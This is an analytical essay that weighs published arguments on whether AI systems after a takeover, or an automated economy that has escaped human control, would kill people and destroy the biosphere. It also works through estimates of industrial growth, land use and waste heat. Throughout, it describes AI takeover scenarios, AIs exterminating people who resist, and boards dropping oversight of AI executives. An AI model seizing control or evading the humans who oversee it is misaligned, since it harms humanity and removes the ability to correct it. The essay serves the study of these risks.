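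The figures for industrial expansion depend on how strong a motive the AIs have to keep people alive. Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85% chance that they would have at least a slight one. They might care a little themselves, or others, such as aliens they meet later, might reward them for sparing people. Another possible motive is *acausal trade*, in which two parties that can never communicate each do what the other would want, because each predicts that the other will do the same. Greenblatt puts the chance that a slight motive would fail to save people at about 20%, so the chance that the motive exists and is enough is about 70%. A 30% chance of a much stronger motive improves the odds slightly, as does the possibility that the AIs don't want to expand quickly.

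Much of the argument depends on the 85%, which is a judgment about the minds of future AIs and can't be checked the way the billionth can. One reader of the notes agreed with the argument's structure but put the chance of even slight caring at no more than 10–15%.

### People could survive while the biosphere does not

Greenblatt points out that an AI with a very weak wish to keep people alive might house them in shelters while it boiled the oceans and destroyed the biosphere. It might also scan their brains and run them as software, which could use as little as a trillionth of its resources. Preserving the Earth takes the most resources of these options, so such an AI would be most likely to skip it.

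Keeping humans alive would take far less energy than sparing the biosphere. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so, as Yudkowsky notes, 800 billion watts would keep all of humanity's bodies going. That is about 1/150,000 of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Growing food under lamps and cleaning the air would take much more, but even with a hundredfold increase, an AI could keep everyone alive and still take more than 99.9% of the energy that now drives the weather and feeds plants.

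So Greenblatt's 25% and 50% are not estimates for the biosphere, and he gives none. On his assumptions, the chance that industry wrecks the biosphere after a takeover should be higher than the 25% chance that it kills a large share of people. An expansion that killed most people by ruining their habitat would also ruin the habitat of most other large species. Industry could also wreck the biosphere while people survived in shelters, which raises the chance further. The takeover itself could kill people without harming the biosphere.

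The motive would also have to extend to the rest of the biosphere, if only indirectly. People in shelters would presumably want a living planet to return to, so an AI that cared about what they wanted, and not just about keeping them alive, would have some reason to preserve it.

### What a weak preference would preserve

Soares thinks that making a very capable AI care even slightly about humans, in a way that lasts once it has thought its goals through, is almost as hard as solving the whole problem of giving AI the right goals. He also thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something *like* humans, but he expects it to build an improved imitation instead of keeping the original humans.

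He compares the AI to people who decide to preserve nature but might then alter it deeply, to end the suffering of wild animals or to suit their own taste. A forest without predators, parasites or hunger might please its keepers, but most of the original species would be gone or greatly changed. An AI with a slight fondness for nature could do the same to the whole planet and regard the result as a success.

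In the post, Soares asserts the first answer without arguing for it in depth, and Christiano complains that Soares is far too confident about the psychology of advanced AI. Christiano thinks that preferences form messily and that there are many ways an AI could come to care a little about the civilisation that made it. But messy preferences could also give an AI reasons to kill people, and Christiano's own list of such reasons includes not liking them, or wanting to turn the Earth in particular into a giant data centre.

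An AI could also prefer a living Earth and still let it die to gain something it wanted more. Delaying a year to spare the Earth would lose the AI only a tiny share of the reachable universe, but that share is still about three galaxies, each with something like a hundred billion stars. Some people give a fixed percentage of their income to charity however rich they become. An AI with that attitude would readily give up the galaxies to spare the Earth. Other people prefer blue cars to red ones but would take a red one if it were $1,000 cheaper. An AI that preferred a living Earth in this way would let it die and keep the galaxies. Greenblatt accepts the distinction. He expects the more generous attitude to be fairly natural, because even people who care mostly about total welfare probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth for one more galaxy.

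### Impatience, rivalry and neglect

Sparing the Earth is a small sacrifice only for an AI that can wait. An AI that valued results this month far above results next month might find a month's delay unacceptable, and it would also value the Earth's materials more than distant ones because it could use them sooner. But Greenblatt notes that an impatient AI also has less to gain from a takeover that takes years, and would be more willing to accept a deal with people.

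Even a patient AI can lose a lot by delaying if it has a rival. Suppose two AIs have equal numbers of factories and each doubles its number every month. If one stops for a month to build shelters or protect a forest, its share of all the factories falls from half to a third, a loss far greater than a billionth. Christiano thinks this kind of conflict is the most likely reason humanity would die out after a takeover. Rivals could avoid the problem by agreeing to spare the Earth, but they could just as well agree to divide it among themselves. Soares expects a single AI to gain a decisive lead so quickly that there would be no long struggle. That would remove this danger, but the outcome would then depend on the preferences of one system.

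Greenblatt also considers the possibility that an AI might fully intend to protect the Earth but neglect to do so, since people and organisations are bad at carrying out small priorities that need few resources and have little to do with their main work. He thinks this is possible but unlikely, because AIs running an enormous industrial project might handle such details better than people do.

### Few deaths, or nearly everyone

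Levin, another writer who has responded to Greenblatt's estimate, gives a 63% chance that superintelligence kills fewer than 1% of people, a 29% chance that it kills everyone or leaves only a few in captivity, and only an 8% chance of anything in between. These figures cover every future with superintelligence, including those without a takeover. If there is a takeover, he expects about 89% of people to die on average, compared with Greenblatt's 50%.

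His main reason is that people would fight back. Greenblatt allows that industry could kill many people as a by-product, but people who saw that the oceans were going to boil would resist desperately. Either they would win, or the AI would decide to exterminate them. Defences also tend to hold until they suddenly collapse. For example, hospitals keep deaths in an epidemic low until they are full, and then deaths can rise more than tenfold. Levin adds that an AI strong enough to kill half of humanity would probably soon be strong enough to kill everyone, so stopping halfway would require an unlikely match between its powers and its intentions.

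The point about resistance is persuasive if people can see the danger coming, but less so if the AI gains control gradually and nobody recognises when to resist. It doesn't apply to the biosphere, because forests and fish can't resist. An AI would therefore have no need to wipe them out, and the damage could stop at almost any point, depending on how much land the machines used before they moved into space. But if Levin is right that an AI would kill people before its industry ruined the planet, nobody would be left to ask it to spare the forests.

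## Could the damage happen without any agent planning it?

Whether an AI would spare the Earth matters only if some AI can make that choice. Two arguments conclude that living things could lose the planet without any person or machine choosing that outcome. One is about economic competition and relies on forces that already shape every market. The other is about evolution among machines that repair and copy themselves. It makes the much stronger claim that no such machines could stay safe for living things in the long run, however good their original goals.

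### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch (2021) tells the story of a *production web*, a network of automated companies that escapes human control. It begins with software that can do most of a manager's job. Companies that use it make faster and better deals, and the others fall behind, so nearly every company adopts it. Highly automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities begin to trade mainly with one another. Robot factories that can build almost anything join them, and in time the network needs nothing from companies outside it. Within a few years, most of its companies have replaced all their workers and given them generous retirement packages.

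People are content at first because goods are so cheap. The low prices also make the companies hard to challenge in court, since competition law deals mainly with harm to consumers. Regulators lose track of the transactions, and even board members can't tell whether their companies still serve people or just keep them happy. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, people depend on them too heavily to shut them down. The companies then gradually use up or ruin things that people need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and the oxygen in the air.

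Critch then changes the details. In one version, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In another, banks automate to keep up with the companies, and countries loosen strict rules because business moves to countries with lax ones. In a much faster version, automated organisations cover the Earth's surface with factories that build more factories. The ending is always the same because competition rewards whichever company produces fastest.

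Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. Persuading the whole group to go somewhere else can be easier than holding one person back. Similarly, if one careful company slows down, a rival takes its customers, so rules that bind every company may achieve more than appeals to any one of them.

A reviewer who greatly admired the post still doubted its assumption that much of the economy always makes the most efficient change available. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may rebel. Such friction would delay the outcome and give governments more time, but it wouldn't obviously prevent it, since Critch's argument requires only that automation win eventually.

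Farmland would probably run out long before oxygen. The air holds about 1.2 million billion tonnes of oxygen, and burning everything alive on Earth would use up only about a thousandth of it. Machines could therefore take over all the world's farmland without making the air noticeably harder to breathe.

### Crops against solar panels

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes how the land might be lost. It sorts the ways AI could kill nearly everyone by who intends the killing: states, institutions, individuals, the AI itself or nobody. In the scenario where nobody intends it, language models take over business correspondence in 2026, humanoid robots become common from 2027, and robots start joining the workforce as legal persons in 2030. Robots soon do most of the world's production and buying, and they outnumber human voters.

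In more and more regions, covering a field with solar panels then pays better than farming it. In some places, pollution that poisons people but doesn't affect machines also rises. People protest, but they have neither the money nor the votes to change anything, and most of them starve within a few years. Critch and Tsimerman present this as a possibility to avoid, not a forecast. The label "unintentional" doesn't fit perfectly, because the machines kill violent protesters as pests. Most of the deaths, though, come from hunger and other side effects of the machine economy.

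Solar panels already collect far more energy than crops do from the same area of land. Based on figures from Matej and colleagues, the plants on the world's cropland store about 0.7 watts per square metre averaged over the year, or half a percent of the sunlight that land absorbs. Panels turn about a fifth of the light that hits them into electricity. Even with half the ground left open between the rows, they would yield about twenty times as much energy as the plants.

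Solar panels don't displace farms because people have to eat and need only so much electricity. Panels on about 2% of the world's cropland could supply all the electricity the world now uses. For panels to cover the rest, demand for electricity would have to grow roughly sixtyfold, and its buyers would have to outbid the buyers of food. The scenario therefore depends on an enormous machine economy and on people losing most of their buying power.

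*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how people might lose influence. Today's economy serves people fairly well because it needs them as workers and customers. In the United States, pay for labour has made up about 60% of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI does the work, less money goes to households, and companies have less reason to make what households want. AI systems might also compete with people for land, energy and raw materials, which would make necessities too expensive even while total output grew.

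Kulveit and colleagues expect politics to make this worse. A government that relies on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, and the companies can use their wealth to influence the law and public opinion. None of this requires a sudden jump in AI's abilities or an AI that seeks power. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making each AI do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent this.

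People might keep a good income by owning shares in AI companies or through a basic income from the state. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this is possible, and describe a milder outcome in which people stay rich but control a shrinking share of the economy. This outcome may not be much milder for the biosphere. Nearly all economic activity could still go into building vast computing infrastructure, which needs land and power however rich people are. Wildlife depends on people to use their money and votes to protect it.

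### Would an aligned company let this happen?

In the discussion under Critch's post, Christiano questioned why a company would maximise production if its AI managers faithfully served its owners. Such a company would automate and grow as fast as its rivals, but it would then spend the proceeds on what its owners wanted. If food or oxygen ran short, it would use its abilities to secure them. On this view, the production web can kill people only if its AIs are misaligned in the ordinary sense, so the best remedy is to align them.

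Critch answered that alignment comes in degrees and that competition reduces it. In his example, a company's board at first meets its AI chief executive regularly to correct its course. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to continue without meeting. The AI may warn that its decisions will now match the board's wishes less closely, but the board accepts this because rival boards are doing the same. Every board would prefer that all of them slow down, but they fail to reach an agreement.

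Critch also warned against treating nearly perfect alignment as perfect, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. The arithmetic is right, but it applies to a company only if each small error makes the next one worse and nobody corrects any of them.

Christiano thought the competitive pressure was far too weak to do this. He imagined an economy that reinvests 99% of its income and an owner who reinvests only 95%, leaving the rest for human needs. He estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, this owner's share would have fallen by about half. If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the fraction of income reinvested, the share falls by only about a third. The table applies that rule to owners who reinvest less.

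| Income the careful owner reinvests | Share of the economy left after 10,000-fold growth, compared with the start |
|---|---|
| 95% | 69% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 50% | 1% |

An owner who kept people fed would therefore hardly fall behind competitors, because feeding them would take a small part of a very rich economy's income. But an owner who left half of a territory wild would fall behind if land limited growth.

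A company can also damage the biosphere while serving its owners perfectly. Suppose clearing a forest earns a company's 10,000 owners $100 million and does $1 billion of damage, spread evenly over 8 billion people. Each owner gains $10,000 and loses about 12 cents. An AI acting only in the owners' interests would clear the forest. Laws against pollution and deforestation exist to prevent this, so the outcome depends largely on whether governments can still enforce them.

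Another participant in the discussion thought the major powers could stop unregulated competition before it caused human extinction. The participant argued that the United States, its allies and China control a large part of the world economy, and have invaded small countries for much less serious reasons. If their AI advisers were honest, leaders would learn that the competition was about to kill everyone, including them, and would have every reason to stop it. Critch was less confident, and gave at least a 10% chance that a race between two or more cultures to give up control of their technology would end in human extinction this century, compared with at most about 3% for a takeover by a single power. Both numbers are personal judgments from 2021.

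The point about governments is strong where leaders' own lives are at stake. But governments have acted slowly on climate change and the loss of species, where most of the harm falls on other people, later generations or animals. They might stop the production web in time to save the food supply, but only after it has taken over most of the wild land.

### Is the pursuit of growth to blame?

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) trace the danger to an economy whose goal is endless growth. Humanity already exceeds seven of nine *planetary boundaries*, which are estimated limits on pressures such as climate change and land clearing. O'Neill and colleagues argue that AI built in such an economy will also learn to pursue exponential growth, and might come to treat people as resources for its own expansion.

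They doubt that better technology alone would help, because of the *rebound effect*. Suppose an AI designs machinery that halves the energy a factory needs for each product. If lower prices then triple the factory's sales, it uses 50% more energy than before. O'Neill and colleagues say that most studies describe AI's environmental effects as positive, but usually cover particular uses and leave out effects on the whole economy.

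O'Neill and colleagues propose *satisficing*, which means meeting several requirements at once without maximising any of them. An AI tasked with giving everyone enough food while keeping forest cover above a fixed level would have no reason to clear the last forest for slightly more output. But anything missing from the list of requirements would remain unprotected. The researchers also favour worker-owned or non-profit AI companies, AI tools rather than independent agents, and caps on resources such as the electricity that data centres use.

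The argument is weakest in explaining how AI would acquire the goal of growth. Companies train models on text and on tasks, and nobody rewards a model for raising national income. The pressure for growth reaches AIs mostly through what their owners ask them to do. A change of ownership might not remove that pressure. The Soviet Union had no private shareholders, but its planners still ruined the Aral Sea by diverting the rivers that fed it to grow cotton.

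A cap is more promising because it limits the damage whatever anyone's goals are. If factories may use only a certain amount of land and energy, greater efficiency can't lead them to use more than that. But the cap has to hold nearly everywhere. In Critch's story, strict countries lose business to lax ones until they loosen their own limits.

### Substrate-needs convergence

A small group of writers argue that the biosphere would be lost even if governments agreed on limits and every AI started with good goals. Their thesis, *substrate-needs convergence*, is that machinery which maintains itself will evolve to make its surroundings better for hardware and therefore worse for organic life. Forrest Landry developed the argument. Remmelt Ellen (2023) gives a less technical version in *The Control Problem* and, in the discussion under it, credits all the technical reasoning to Landry.

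Instrumental convergence concerns the plans of an agent that wants something. Landry and Ellen are concerned with side effects that nobody plans or even notices. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. General AI will come to run machinery that maintains itself. Parts wear out, so the machinery must include the mines, chemical plants and factories that replace them.
2. This machinery affects its surroundings in more ways than any controller can detect, predict and correct.
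3. Some of these effects happen to help the parts that cause them to last longer or to spread, so those parts become more common.
4. No amount of intelligence provides enough control to stop this selection.
5. Hardware needs conditions that organisms can't survive.

The machinery therefore ends up making the Earth uninhabitable, whatever goals it began with.

Suppose one design of ventilation unit leaks a chemical that kills moss and insects. Nearby machines clog less often and last longer, so automated factories order more units of that design. The chemical spreads even though no person or AI decided to poison anything.

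In *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, Will Petillo summarizes the argument in nine steps and tries to show only that it is plausible. His post opens the series *Substrate Needs Convergence*, which makes the much stronger claim that a self-sufficient AI compatible with biological life is impossible in principle, and that the only way to be safe is therefore never to build one.

No machinery yet maintains itself in the required sense, since every chip factory depends on people at many points. But Ellen counts any economy that runs without human workers as general AI, however it came about, so the production web would qualify. If competition can produce such an economy, the first premise is reasonable, and the dispute is about what would happen next.

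### Do machines need a world that kills organisms?

Ellen's main example is temperature. Making chips involves melting silicon at about 1,400 °C, and computers work best when very cold. A human body would burn or freeze at these extremes. Petillo considers this incompatibility uncontroversial, and adds that chip-making uses deadly chemicals and that industry has already harmed the environment as it expanded.

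However, a furnace only needs to be hot inside. Chip factories operate next to towns, and technicians can walk through a data centre in ordinary clothes. Ellen concedes that machines can control temperature and pressure locally, but argues that hardware would also need countless subtler conditions that no controller could manage. It is hard to judge how dangerous these conditions would be without knowing what they are.

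The argument could work with a weaker premise, that hardware can tolerate poisoned air and bare ground even if it doesn't need them. As Petillo points out, machines wouldn't need a living environment as people do. They would also take land from plants, as roads and factories already do. But in this version the damage depends on how far industry spreads, which people or AIs could limit.

One reply, in *Designing for perpetual control*, is that a society of AIs, like a human one, would have to control itself, because very powerful technology could destroy the AIs along with everything around them. The AIs would therefore have a strong reason to become good at preventing disasters. This should help prevent wars and dangerous experiments, which also threaten hardware, but it would do less to prevent pollution that harms only living things.

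### Can design outrun selection?

Ellen, in *The convergent dynamic we missed*, reports Landry's estimate that selection among the parts of self-maintaining machinery would take less than 500 years to cause extinction across whole ecosystems. Life took about 3.7 billion years to get from its beginnings to humans, who are causing mass extinction. Ellen gives four reasons why machines would be so much faster:

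- They would start with working software and factories, whereas the first living things started from nothing.
- Standard hardware lets useful code spread by copying, with little need to rearrange matter.
- Factories can produce new parts in days to months, while people take decades to reproduce.
- The Earth is much further from what hardware needs than from what organisms need, so machines would change it more.

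The last reason is odd, since a greater change should take longer, all else being equal. Ellen gives no calculation for the 500 years, but a simple one shows the figure is possible. Suppose machines replace their parts every three months, and one part in a million has a side effect that makes its design spread 1% faster each generation. If nothing interferes, that design will make up half of all parts after about 1,400 generations, or 350 years.

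A critic replied to Ellen that deliberate engineering works much faster than selection, so an AI that wanted a living Earth could redesign its machines many times before a harmful side effect spread far. Ellen answered that selection is more thorough, because it acts on every physical interaction between a machine and its surroundings, while a designer considers only a few. For example, people invented the camera far faster than evolution produced the eye, but a camera doesn't heal or clean itself.

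The comparison supports both sides. Evolution found useful features that engineers left out, but it took an immense amount of time, whereas engineers can recall a faulty camera within weeks of learning about the fault. Ellen's point matters only for faults that the designers never discover.

Selection doesn't always determine how intelligent beings behave. Another critic noted that evolution favours having more children, but people in the twenty-first century are having fewer, because they have other goals and the means to act on them. Selection might eventually favour groups that keep having large families, but it hasn't overridden people's choices so far.

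### Could AIs leave, or keep the place clean?

The critic who defended engineering also suggested that a well-meaning AI could put most of its industry on planets where nobody lives. Ellen generally answers that such proposals concern what robots decide to do, while the argument concerns effects that the robots don't track. Some machines would probably stay behind, and their parts would remain under selection.

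Checking that no self-maintaining factories operate on Earth would be much easier than tracking every side effect of ones that do, because factories are large, hot and visible from orbit. Moving industry off Earth would therefore simplify the control problem, but some authority would still have to want a ban on such factories and enforce it for centuries.

Other critics ask why AIs couldn't value clean surroundings. One compared this to a child who learns to use the toilet and keeps the habit for life. The same critic pointed out that most Hindus in India have refused to eat cows for many generations, even though people are hungry. Intelligent beings can evidently restrain themselves for a long time, even when it requires sacrifice.

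Ellen replied that cows and people thrive in the same conditions, that cows provide milk, and that a few thousand years is short by evolutionary standards. The last point fits poorly with a forecast of extinction in under 500 years. Ellen's better answer is that almost all machines would have to restrain themselves, because a small group that didn't could keep multiplying until it outnumbered the rest. That is true unless the restrained majority also finds and dismantles the machines that break the rules.

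An AI that believed the argument might also shut itself down or rebuild itself out of living tissue. Ellen responds that such a rebuilt system would no longer be artificial. This reply defends the thesis but concedes that there is a way out. Ellen also thinks it reckless to stake all life on a commercially built AI understanding the problem and choosing to end its own existence.

### How much control would be enough?

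Nearly all these replies assume that an AI could control its own machinery. The argument depends most on the premise that it couldn't. Readers of Petillo's summary identified this premise as the crux, and Petillo agrees that the conclusion fails without it.

Ellen breaks control into five steps. A controller must detect what is happening, model it, simulate what will follow, compare the result with its goals, and act to correct any difference. Each step has limits. Sensors miss things, models leave things out, and corrections arrive late. Ellen argues that these gaps multiply from step to step, and that greater intelligence doesn't remove them, because a more intelligent system has more parts that can interact in unexpected ways.

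Petillo uses two examples from physics to show why predicting an AI's effects on the world might fail. The molecules in a box of gas move chaotically, but their motions average out, so the pressure is predictable. When three bodies orbit one another, tiny measurement errors can grow until the forecast is useless. Petillo suspects that an AI's effects are more like the three bodies than the gas.

A system can be hard to predict and still easy to control. The James Webb Space Telescope follows an unstable orbit and would drift away without the small corrections engineers make every few weeks. They don't need to know where it would be in a hundred years, because they can measure its position and adjust its course.

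Control over selection doesn't have to be perfect either. It only has to remove harmful parts at least as fast as selection multiplies them. In the example of the design that spreads 1% faster in each generation, removing 0.5% of the harmful parts each time would double the 350 years to about 700, and removing 1% would stop the spread.

Ellen's strongest reply is that inspectors can remove only what they recognise. The harmful parts they miss then have less competition, so inspection itself selects for parts that are hard to detect. Parasites show that evading detection can work even against a much more intelligent host. *Toxoplasma*, a single-celled parasite that reproduces in cats, makes infected rats lose their fear of the smell of cats. It also infects about 30% of people, few of whom know they have it.

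The critics have proposed stronger defences than an immune system. Copies of an AI could compare their software and switch off any copy that had changed, so corruption would have to strike many copies in the same way at once. They also suggest a hundred layers of protection, each of which reports the failure of any other. If each layer independently misses one fault in ten, the chance that all hundred miss the same fault is one in 10¹⁰⁰. But if one fault in a thousand is of a kind that every layer misses, a hundred layers are no safer than three independent ones. Ellen accepts that error correction works for flipped bits in a computer's memory, but doubts that it works for vaguer problems, such as the combined side effects of thousands of factories.

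Inspectors could watch the biosphere as well as the machines, because a part that hid its workings still couldn't hide the loss of most of the world's forests. An AI that monitored tree cover, insects and air chemistry could shut down industry in a damaged region before it knew which part was responsible. This defence would fail if the harm appeared only after a long delay, or if the machinery had become too widespread to switch off. Petillo has suggested that a late shutdown could make things worse, because only the parts that resisted it would be left to multiply.

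Defenders of the argument also point to failures in tightly controlled systems. In 2024, a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 Max in flight, even though two earlier crashes had led to much closer scrutiny of the aircraft. The accident shows that careful organisations still miss things. But regulators grounded similar aircraft within a day and had them inspected, so the error didn't spread through the fleet.

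Nobody has yet settled the question with a proof. Petillo leaves the premise about control unproved. When a reader asked for the proof, Ellen said that people would first have to understand the premises and the structure of the reasoning, which takes long conversations. In *Fundamental Controllability Limits*, Ellen describes a research field for checking both the premises and the logic. *The Control Problem* mentions dozens of mathematical results that seem to limit what an AI could detect, predict or correct. Those results may well rule out complete control, but the argument needs to show that the control available is less than the control required, and Ellen doesn't estimate either amount.

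## How soon could machine industry overload the Earth?

Landry and Ellen fear side effects that no controller would notice. A growing machine economy would also have two obvious effects, giving off heat and covering land. Both are easy to calculate for an industry of a given size, but it is much harder to estimate how fast industry could reach that size.

### Factories that build factories

It takes about twenty years to raise a new worker, so today's economy can't double its workforce quickly, however many machines it builds. Robots that could do every job in mines, steelworks and factories would remove that limit, because they could build more robots and the mines and plants to supply them. Only the network as a whole would need to be able to copy itself, not each robot. Greenblatt and others call this kind of growth industrial expansion.

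Davidson and Hadshar divide the growth of machine industry into three stages in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they describe as a rough research note. In the first stage, AI directs human workers, watching them through cameras and advising each one. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this would raise physical output about tenfold, through better workers, better-run firms and office staff moving to manual jobs. In the second stage, robots replace the workers, and the number of robots doubles in about a year. In the third stage, nanotechnology, extremely small machines build almost anything, and their number could double in days or weeks.

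The figure of one year comes from two rough calculations. The first is that American manufacturers produce about half the value of their buildings and equipment each year, so they could replace them all in about two years. Running factories day and night under better management might cut that to one. The second starts from a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does the work of six people. It would earn back its price in five months, but the robots would also have to build their own factories, which raises the estimate to between one and two years. Free AI labour then lowers it to about one year. At one point in the appendix, Davidson and Hadshar say "a few years" instead.

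They expect growth to speed up because products get cheaper as factories make more of them. The third stage has much weaker support. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, which shows that complicated things can reproduce quickly, but unlike machine industry, these animals don't have to make steel or computer chips.

### An estimate from American industry

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) bases a similar estimate on much better data. The US government publishes input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from all the others. Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, combined these tables with data on the equipment each industry owns and how fast that equipment wears out. The full calculation is in *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1*.

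If people consume nothing and the economy reinvests everything, output has only three uses:

x = Ax + Dx + gKx.

Here x lists what each industry produces in a year. Ax is the material they use up, Dx is the equipment that replaces what has worn out, and Kx is all the equipment they need to produce x. The economy grows at the rate g, so it must add gKx of new equipment each year. The largest g that satisfies the equation is the von Neumann growth rate.

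In a hypothetical economy that makes only machines, each dollar of yearly output requires machines worth $1.20, uses up 30 cents of materials and wears out 10 cents of equipment. That leaves 60 cents for new machines, so the stock of machines grows at 0.60/1.20, or 50% a year, and doubles in about 17 months.

The table shows how Binder's result for the real economy changes as he adds complications. In the middle column, factories run day and night but stop for maintenance. In the last column they never stop.

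| What the calculation includes (each row adds to the one above) | Doubling time with maintenance (months) | Doubling time without stops (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 10 | 6 |
| The cost of robots and computers | 11 | 7 |
| Harder mining and a switch away from fossil fuels | 12 | 7 |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 14 | 9 |
| People consuming part of the output | 26 | 15 |

The calculation assumes that AI and robots can do every job that production needs, but that no other technology improves. It also assumes that a robot costs $30,000. Binder plays down the effect of higher costs for robots and computers, but his table shows that a tenfold increase would lengthen the doubling time from 11 months to 18.

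*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* explains that today's economy couldn't immediately grow this fast because it makes too many consumer goods and services and too little machinery and metal. Binder expects electricity generation to double in about four years, then again in two.

Growth could later be faster than the table shows. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, Binder estimates doubling times of four to eight months using past or present methods. Robots don't need offices, and a fast-growing economy would do better with cheap equipment that wears out quickly. It could also return to older methods, some from 1947, that used more labour and fewer machines. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, he considers better technology and designs a solar power system to last only one year. Within about ten days, the system could generate as much energy as it took to make, and the energy supply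 could double every ten days to a month. This limit applies only to energy, and Binder thinks robots and chips might slow the rest of the economy.

### What might slow it down

Raw materials would probably not stop the first few doublings. Mining is only about 1% of output, so even much costlier ore would have little effect. Oil is the exception, since reserves would largely run out by the time the economy had grown fourfold. Switching to solar power and batteries at the prices Binder expects for 2030 would lengthen the doubling time from about 11 months to 18. Binder agreed with a reader that his four hours of battery storage are far too little for reliable solar power.

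The supply of scarcer materials would matter later, as industry grows. To supply 510 terawatts (trillion watts), about 25 times the power humanity uses now, Binder's solar design would need less than half the world's known copper reserves but more than the known reserves of tin, iodine and caesium. People can extract iodine from seawater, and he thinks designs without caesium should be possible.

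In the discussion under *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, a reader argued that advanced chip factories would be the bottleneck because they are complex and take a long time to build. Binder answered that chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs. The reader was not convinced, and Binder admitted he hadn't studied the industry in detail. His answer is reasonable on cost, but a small industry can still delay a large one if more spending can't speed its growth.

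Another reader asked who would buy all the output: "who is buying a car every other day?" Someone replied that a robot colony on an alien planet could keep building factories whether or not the native animals wanted anything. The questioner objected that this assumes people have lost control. But demand could support a lot of growth even under human control. Binder calculates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is over three doublings. Arms races could support many more doublings.

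Regulation is the most obvious way to limit machine industry. Binder expects it to slow the robots but not stop them, because business would move to the countries with the loosest rules, as in Critch's story. That argument is weaker against an agreement between the major powers, who could refuse to sell chips and machine tools to anyone who broke it.

A forum user who shared Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, commented that Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but shows very little about how likely it is. This is fair, because the tables show how fast factories could multiply if labour were no obstacle, and how likely that is depends on robotics and politics.

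### How much heat would it give off?

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. A car's motion warms its brakes and the air, and a computer turns almost all its electricity into heat. This *waste heat* leaves the Earth as infrared radiation, and the planet must become slightly warmer to radiate more.

Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power. Spread over the Earth's surface of 510 trillion square metres, the waste heat averages about 0.04 watts per square metre. Greenhouse gases and other human influences on the atmosphere add about 2.7 watts per square metre, according to *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024), so waste heat is a negligible part of today's warming.

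It would take 510 terawatts to add 1 watt per square metre over the whole globe. If energy use grows at a steady rate r, the time to get from E₀ to E is

t = ln(E/E₀) / r.

Going from 20 terawatts to 510 is a 25.5-fold increase, or 4.7 doublings. That would take about 160 years at 2% a year, which is close to the average since industrialisation, and less than five years with yearly doubling. If the first two doublings took four years and two years, as Binder expects for electricity, and later ones took a year each, it would take nearly nine years.

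Balbi and Lingam's formula converts the heat into warming. For small amounts of heat, the rise in temperature is roughly

ΔT ≈ T₀ × Q / [S(1 − A)].

T₀ is the present average surface temperature, 288 kelvin (15 °C), and Q is the added heat. S is the strength of sunlight at the Earth, 1,360 watts per square metre, and A is the share the planet reflects, about 0.3. One extra watt per square metre therefore warms the Earth by about 0.3 °C. The formula leaves out the climate's responses. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground. Including these effects, the eventual warming would be about 0.8 °C.

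A rise of 0.8 °C would do serious damage, especially on top of greenhouse warming, but it would not make the Earth unfit for complex life. The danger is continued growth. An industry doubling every year would produce 2 watts of heat per square metre a year later, and 64 five years after that.

### Solar power adds less heat but takes land

The arithmetic so far assumes that the energy comes from fossil fuels or nuclear reactions, which add heat by releasing stored energy. Sunlight warms the Earth whether or not anyone collects it. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, therefore call solar and wind power thermodynamically safe, which is a slight overstatement because dark solar panels absorb light that the ground would have reflected.

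In Balbi and Lingam's ideal case, a perfectly black panel turns all the light into electricity, and the extra heat is 30% of the power produced. Real panels add more heat for each unit of electricity. A panel that turns 20% of the light into electricity and reflects 5% adds about a third of a unit over a forest that reflects 12%, and one and a half units over a bright desert that reflects 35%. A nuclear plant releases more still, about three units, including the electricity itself, which becomes heat when people use it.

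The larger problem is land. A solar farm yields roughly 20 watts per square metre of ground, averaged over day and night, so 510 terawatts would take 25.5 million square kilometres. That is about a sixth of all land, or 1.6 times the area now used for crops worldwide. Solar farms could fill the deserts first, but after 2.5 more doublings they would cover every continent.

Better panels would not delay this for long. Binder's design yields about 40 watts per square metre, so all the land on Earth could supply about 6,000 terawatts. The design halves the area needed for any amount of power, but an economy that doubles every year would use up that gain in a year.

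A solar-powered machine economy would therefore destroy habitats well before it overheated the planet. Panels producing 20 watts per square metre would supply about 1,500 terawatts if they covered half the land, and most of the forests and grasslands could be gone by then. Even if the panels added as much heat as they produced in electricity, they would directly warm the planet by only about 0.9 °C.

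### Published dates for overheating

Balbi and Lingam wanted to know how long any technological civilisation could keep expanding on a planet like ours. They did not set out to study AI. They assume that energy use grows by 1–3% a year from its level in 1800, and they use two warming thresholds. The first is 6 °C, which makes biodiversity collapse worldwide in some ecological simulations. The second is 42 °C, at which so much water vapour would reach the upper atmosphere that the planet could lose its oceans to space. They find that a planet would cross these thresholds within about 1,000 years of the start of growth.

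Applying their formula to today's 20 terawatts gives the dates below. The table covers fuels and nuclear power but leaves out the climate's own responses, which would make the dates earlier.

| Growth in energy use | Years to 1 watt per m² | Years to 6 °C | Years to 42 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 324 | 626 | 839 |
| 2% a year | 162 | 313 | 419 |
| 15% a year | 22 | 42 | 56 |
| Doubling every two years | 9 | 18 | 24 |
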